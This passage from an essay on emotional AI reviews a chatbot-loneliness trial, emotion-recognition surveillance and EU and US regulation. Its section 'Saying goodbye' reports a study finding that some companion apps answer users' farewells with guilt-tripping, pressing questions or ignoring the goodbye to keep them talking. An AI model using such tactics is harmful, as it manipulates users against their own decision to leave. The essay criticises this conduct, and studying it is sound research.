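The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from a randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked), making nine groups.

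At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time spent socializing with people, compulsive use of the chatbot, and emotional dependence on it, including distress at separation. They adjusted for each participant's starting levels and how long they talked per day. The table shows how the two voices compared with text.

| Version of the chatbot | Minutes a day | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) |
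|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | baseline | baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 0.04 lower | 0.07 lower |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 0.03 lower | 0.11 lower |

So the most emotionally expressive version produced the least dependence, contrary to what one might fear. But these comparisons adjust for time spent with the chatbot, and the engaging voice kept people talking about 40% longer than text did. Participants who talked longer were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. If longer conversations cause any of that, the adjustment hides part of the engaging voice's harm. The advantages of voice also faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

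But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have had more reason to keep talking. People who started out lonely were very likely to end up lonely, and participants more prone to emotional attachment also tended to be lonelier at the end.

Unexpectedly, people who discussed personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Regulating companion apps but not ordinary assistants could therefore miss people who come to rely on a chatbot that mostly helps them think about history or work.

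Overall, loneliness fell slightly during the four weeks, and so did socializing. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't rule out holidays or the change of season as the cause. All the effects were small, and most participants had never used a companion app. Someone who spends three hours a night with a chatbot lover may be affected quite differently from someone who spends five minutes with ChatGPT because a study requires it.

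There is better evidence that companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Chat Bots Can Be Your Companions*, marketing professor Stefano Puntoni discusses experiments he ran with Julian De Freitas and others. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. The longest experiment lasted a week, so the results don't rule out a worse outcome over months. But they support Yonck's hope for machines that ward off loneliness, and these companions reduced it without reading anyone's face or pulse.

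### Saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and other colleagues then studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had a GPT model pose as a human user on six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

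Some replies hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or suggested that the companion would be hurt if the user abandoned it. About four in ten replies used at least one of these tactics. One app, Flourish, used none, so companies can evidently build companions without them.

Because the user was a language model, this part of the research shows how the apps behave but not how people react. The researchers tested people's reactions separately, on about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as ordinary ones, because people were curious or angry rather than enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, much as Velez and colleagues' covertly persuasive chatbot made its users slightly less keen to continue.

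This is a clearer case of emotional manipulation than Yonck's shop, because the user has already decided to leave and the app uses guilt or curiosity to change that decision. It also shows how simulated feeling can do harm even when users know what a chatbot is, since someone who knows the companion can't be hurt may still feel cruel for closing the app. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research on Replika in which dependent users often felt that the chatbot had its own needs, which they had to meet.

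Fang and colleagues cite other research which found that people who see a chatbot as conscious or humanlike often feel less lonely and get on better socially. The appearance of feeling may therefore be part of why companions help. A designer could keep the warmth, remove the pleading, and test the result as De Freitas and colleagues did, by having a simulated user say goodbye a few hundred times.

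## Sensors that read emotion in public: privacy, standards and regulation

In his February 2017 essay for Affectiva's blog, Yonck describes how, if a city or even a stretch of countryside had enough cameras and sensors, someone could link them to read people's expressions, gestures, posture and heart rate as they went about their day. Machines could then follow nonverbal communication as well as the people nearby do, and perhaps better. Unlike someone who confides in a chatbot, the people observed would not have chosen to interact with the system.

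Yonck offers this as an example of what new infrastructure will make possible. He puts privacy and security "aside for the moment" and later treats them mainly as obstacles to the industry. In its description on Mohrbooks' rights page, the publisher warns more plainly that emotion recognition "could lead to advanced surveillance".

Affectiva sells emotion recognition, so a city full of networked cameras would be good for its business. Yonck's essay appeared on the company's blog eleven days before *Heart of the Machine* came out. Fishpond's listing shows that Affectiva's chief executive, Rana el Kaliouby, endorsed the first edition, and Booktopia credits her with the foreword to the 2020 paperback. None of this shows that Affectiva paid Yonck or changed his mind. But a guest on a company's blog has little reason to dwell on the weaknesses of its product, and Yonck writes in the essay that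 these technologies are "rapidly becoming capable of accurately reading" people's feelings but gives no error rates.

### What the sensors would learn, and who would know it

Emotional data means recorded signals, such as a pulse or a frown, and the feelings inferred from them. A camera recording of a woman frowning outside a clinic would reveal little on its own. But a chain of sensors could show that her pulse jumped at the clinic door, that she came out with her shoulders slumped, and that she then stood outside a solicitor's office for ten minutes. The city would hold this record, and so might the police, the contractor that runs the cameras, or anyone who broke into the system. An insurer or an employer might pay for it.

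Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In 2024 it emerged that Network Rail, Britain's railway infrastructure operator, had tested Amazon's Rekognition software at several stations, scanning passengers for emotional responses and demographic traits without their consent. Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, reports that the aims were to review customer satisfaction and to "maximise advertising and retail revenue." The second aim is close to that of Yonck's shop, though the passengers were there to travel rather than to shop. After a public backlash, the UK's Information Commissioner began reviewing whether the trial was legal.

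People often read one another's faces in public, and few would call it a violation. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg used this point against critics of CCTV, arguing that if someone may watch the street from a window, critics need to show what makes the way a camera operates worse. Annabelle Lever replied that the state has coercive power over the people it films, and Benjamin Goold that institutions can monitor continuously and keep records, but neither persuaded Ryberg.

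Prégent (2026) responds to Ryberg's challenge in *Emotional privacy*, a Leiden doctoral thesis. People show some emotions involuntarily, but they also manage what they show, as a nurse does when she keeps alarm off her face. Prégent calls this expressive ability, and argues that a person's right to emotional privacy is violated only when something defeats that ability. An unusually perceptive friend doesn't defeat it, because the friend shares the situation and can change their mind when corrected. A machine that classifies inner states from data makes a one-sided diagnosis. Prégent grants that each improvement on human perception may be small, but says that together they can create a different practice, as happened when mobile phones became smartphones.

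This explains well why people might mind a machine more than a neighbor. It is less secure as a reply to Ryberg, because Prégent discusses "fully functional" systems and assumes that they have, by definition, already become a different practice. Goold's more mundane point about records may be enough for Yonck's city, since a neighbor at a window soon forgets most faces and can't compare notes with people at four hundred other windows.

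### How often the sensors would be wrong

No fully functional system for reading emotion in public exists. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which became the standard review of whether faces reveal feelings. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but found that expressions vary considerably between cultures, situations and individuals, and that a scowl can accompany any of several emotions, or none.

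Later work also found problems in the training data. In *The Unbearable (Technical) Unreliability of Automated Facial Emotion Recognition* (2022), Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli found that large and varied groups of human observers agreed poorly on the emotions in photographs of faces. Developers use judgments like these to train and score their systems, so when observers disagree, a system has no settled right answer to match.

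European lawmakers accepted much of this criticism. The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote the Act's preamble on the "limited reliability" of emotion recognition and its failure to generalize across people and settings.

A detector's errors matter more when the emotion it looks for is rare. In an invented example, 100 of the 10,000 people who pass a camera are hostile. The detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

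| Passers-by | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile | 80 | 20 |
| 9,900 not hostile | 990 | 8,910 |
| All 10,000 | 1,070 | 8,930 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 people flagged, about 7%, are hostile. Yet the vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 90% of passers-by correctly. Even if engineers cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, false alarms would still outnumber correct ones, 99 to 80.

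Chaining cameras together would help if their mistakes were independent, but they may well repeat the same ones. A man whose resting face looks angry to the first camera will probably look angry to the second. Even a correct flag shows only that someone is hostile, and most people are sometimes hostile without hitting anyone.

A guard who trusts the detector will treat the 990 much as he treats the 80. He may follow them or turn them away, and they can't easily prove that they were calm. The Institute for the Future of Work gives the examples of software that labels a job applicant "anxious" or a protester "agitated", which affects their prospects in ways they can't challenge. Misreadings also undermine the ability that Prégent wants to protect, because keeping a straight face doesn't help if the machine reads it as hostile. Better accuracy would help the people whom the system misreads,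 but it would expose more of what everyone else feels.

### Yonck's safeguards

The most concrete safeguard in Yonck's essay is for the industry to set standards early, without assuming that people will keep using the technology as they do today. He compares this with the internet, whose architects made assumptions about trust that failed as the network grew and became commercial. Some of today's security holes date from that early period. The comparison is a good one, because engineers might design a protocol so that a care robot can report a patient's mood to a nurse, and find ten years later that the same message goes to the patient's insurer.

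Yonck also expects attitudes to privacy to be very different within a few decades, which would make some uses more acceptable. People who write protocols for recording and reproducing "discrete units of emotion" might therefore want to allow for a world where sharing them is popular entertainment. This conflicts with the lesson he draws from the internet's history, which is to build in less trust than seems necessary now. A standard could accommodate both by keeping all sharing off until the person concerned turns it on, but Yonck doesn't propose that.

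The standards came late. McStay (2020), in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, urged governments to regulate while regulators, campaigners and companies still broadly agreed that privacy mattered. McStay later chaired an IEEE engineering standard, 7014.1, dated 2026, nine years after Yonck's essay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason companies were finding the Act harder to comply with than expected. It also postpones the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Yonck was right that early standards would matter, though their absence has so far harmed the industry less than the people those rules would protect.

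His next safeguard is public foresight. In the unsigned review that Mohrbooks reproduces, Yonck says it is in everyone's interest to explore where the technology might lead "while we still have time to influence" the outcome. This is compatible with his belief that the technology is coming regardless, because people can accept that emotion recognition will exist and still decide where to allow it. But foresight requires somebody to announce a system before switching it on, so it could not help the railway passengers, who heard about the cameras only after the trial.

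Yonck also wants human values to guide development. Alsop (2025) interviewed him for *Emotional Machines and the Shape of Tomorrow*, an episode of the podcast Crazy Wisdom. By Alsop's summary, Yonck thinks technologies reflect their makers' values and blind spots, and therefore calls for more thoughtful design. The station cameras bear this out, since they reflected human values that included an interest in advertising revenue. But a call for human values leaves open whose values count when passengers and advertisers want different things, and who can make the operator comply.

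The last and strangest safeguard is merging with superintelligent AI. Kurzweil says this requires technology that can understand and master human emotion. Merging would therefore need far more emotional data than a city's cameras collect, and it does nothing to protect people who walk past those cameras today. It would also leave people dependent on whoever owned the AI.

Yonck has sounded more modest recently. In *The Mind at the End of the Universe with Richard Yonck*, a 2026 podcast interview with Fisher, he discussed "hybrid intelligence", in which AI does the fast and repetitive work while people supply intuition and check the results. He doubted that a singularity would arrive on a fixed date. He also mentioned "digital serfdom" and "digital feudalism", though in a discussion of whether machines might become conscious. The two talked at length about work and education but proposed nothing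 new on emotional data.

### "Regulation overreach" and the European rules

In the 2017 essay, Yonck worried that public concern about privacy might lead to "regulation overreach". His prediction that bans would not stop the technology is probably right about its invention, but bans usually target its use. A law that stops a school from scanning its pupils' faces protects those pupils even if a company abroad keeps selling the scanner.

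The European Union took roughly this approach. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the Commission explains that the ban covers these settings because workers and students are in a weak position. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission counts any physical or virtual space where people work as a workplace and applies the ban to recruitment too. The medical exception covers therapeutic devices but not general monitoring for stress or burnout, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft or fraud.

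The ban applies only to inferring emotions from biometric data, meaning data from the body or behavior, such as a face or a voice. It would not cover a chatbot that infers emotions from what people type. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software may also detect a smile, as long as it doesn't infer that the person is happy. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover systems that detect drowsiness in drivers.

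The ban doesn't protect customers either. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* gives the Commission's example of a supermarket, which may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy. It could still point them at shoppers, provided it doesn't also track the staff. Yonck's city would face the same problem on every street, since its cameras would also capture bus drivers and road sweepers at work.

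The ban does not cover police use either. According to a paper by the legal scholar Bouchagiar, summarized by PYMNTS, the European Parliament had wanted to forbid police from inferring emotions at all. The final Act instead classes such systems as high-risk and regulates them.

Most other emotion recognition is also high-risk, but the July 2026 amendments moved the start date for the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market before then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that installed Yonck's network next year could therefore run it for more than two years before the high-risk rules applied.

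The Act's transparency duties took effect sooner, on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Anyone who uses emotion recognition on people generally has to tell them. Under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Covington summarized them, everyone, including children, had to be informed no later than their first exposure. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that notice alone doesn't make a system lawful.

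In the EU, this duty would have ended the secrecy of a trial like Network Rail's. It does less for people who can't avoid the sensors. A shopper who sees a notice can go to another shop, but if someone lives in a city with chained cameras, they will still read her emotions after she has been told.

Data protection law fills some of the gaps. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's general data protection rules by using AI to analyze emotions in recorded voices. The authority ordered the bank to stop, and its decision covered customers as well as employees. But the data protection rules apply only to personal data, and Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* notes that emotional data doesn't always qualify. A camera that measures the mood of a crowd without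 identifying anyone might fall outside the rules.

Regulation shows little sign of the overreach that Yonck feared. Lawmakers banned emotion recognition in two settings, delayed most of the remaining rules, and still largely allow it on public streets.

His forecast about privacy attitudes is harder to judge, because he gave it a few decades. People already tell chatbots things they would once have kept to themselves, which counts in his favor. But they choose to do that, and when somebody collected their emotional data without asking, as at the railway stations, they objected much as they might have in 2017. In more than a hundred interviews and a UK national survey, McStay found only a weak consensus on privacy, among parties with different motives.

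### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have concentrated on regulating companion chatbots rather than cameras that read emotion. The California Legislature's *California SB 243* (2025), which the governor signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", a phrase from the law quoted in Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243*. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to give clear notice that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. From July 2027, they must also report annually, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

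New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. It too requires a protocol for suicidal users, and Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* reports that it also requires a reminder, at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, that the companion isn't human.

Users can enforce California's law themselves, an advantage over much of what Yonck proposed. They can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The suicide protocols also address a danger that a standard for recording emotions would not cover. But neither law forbids companion apps from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, as some do to keep them talking.

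The notices are probably the weakest part. In the interview with Fisher, Yonck recalled ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. Students and colleagues talked to it as though it were a person, even though they knew it was a program.
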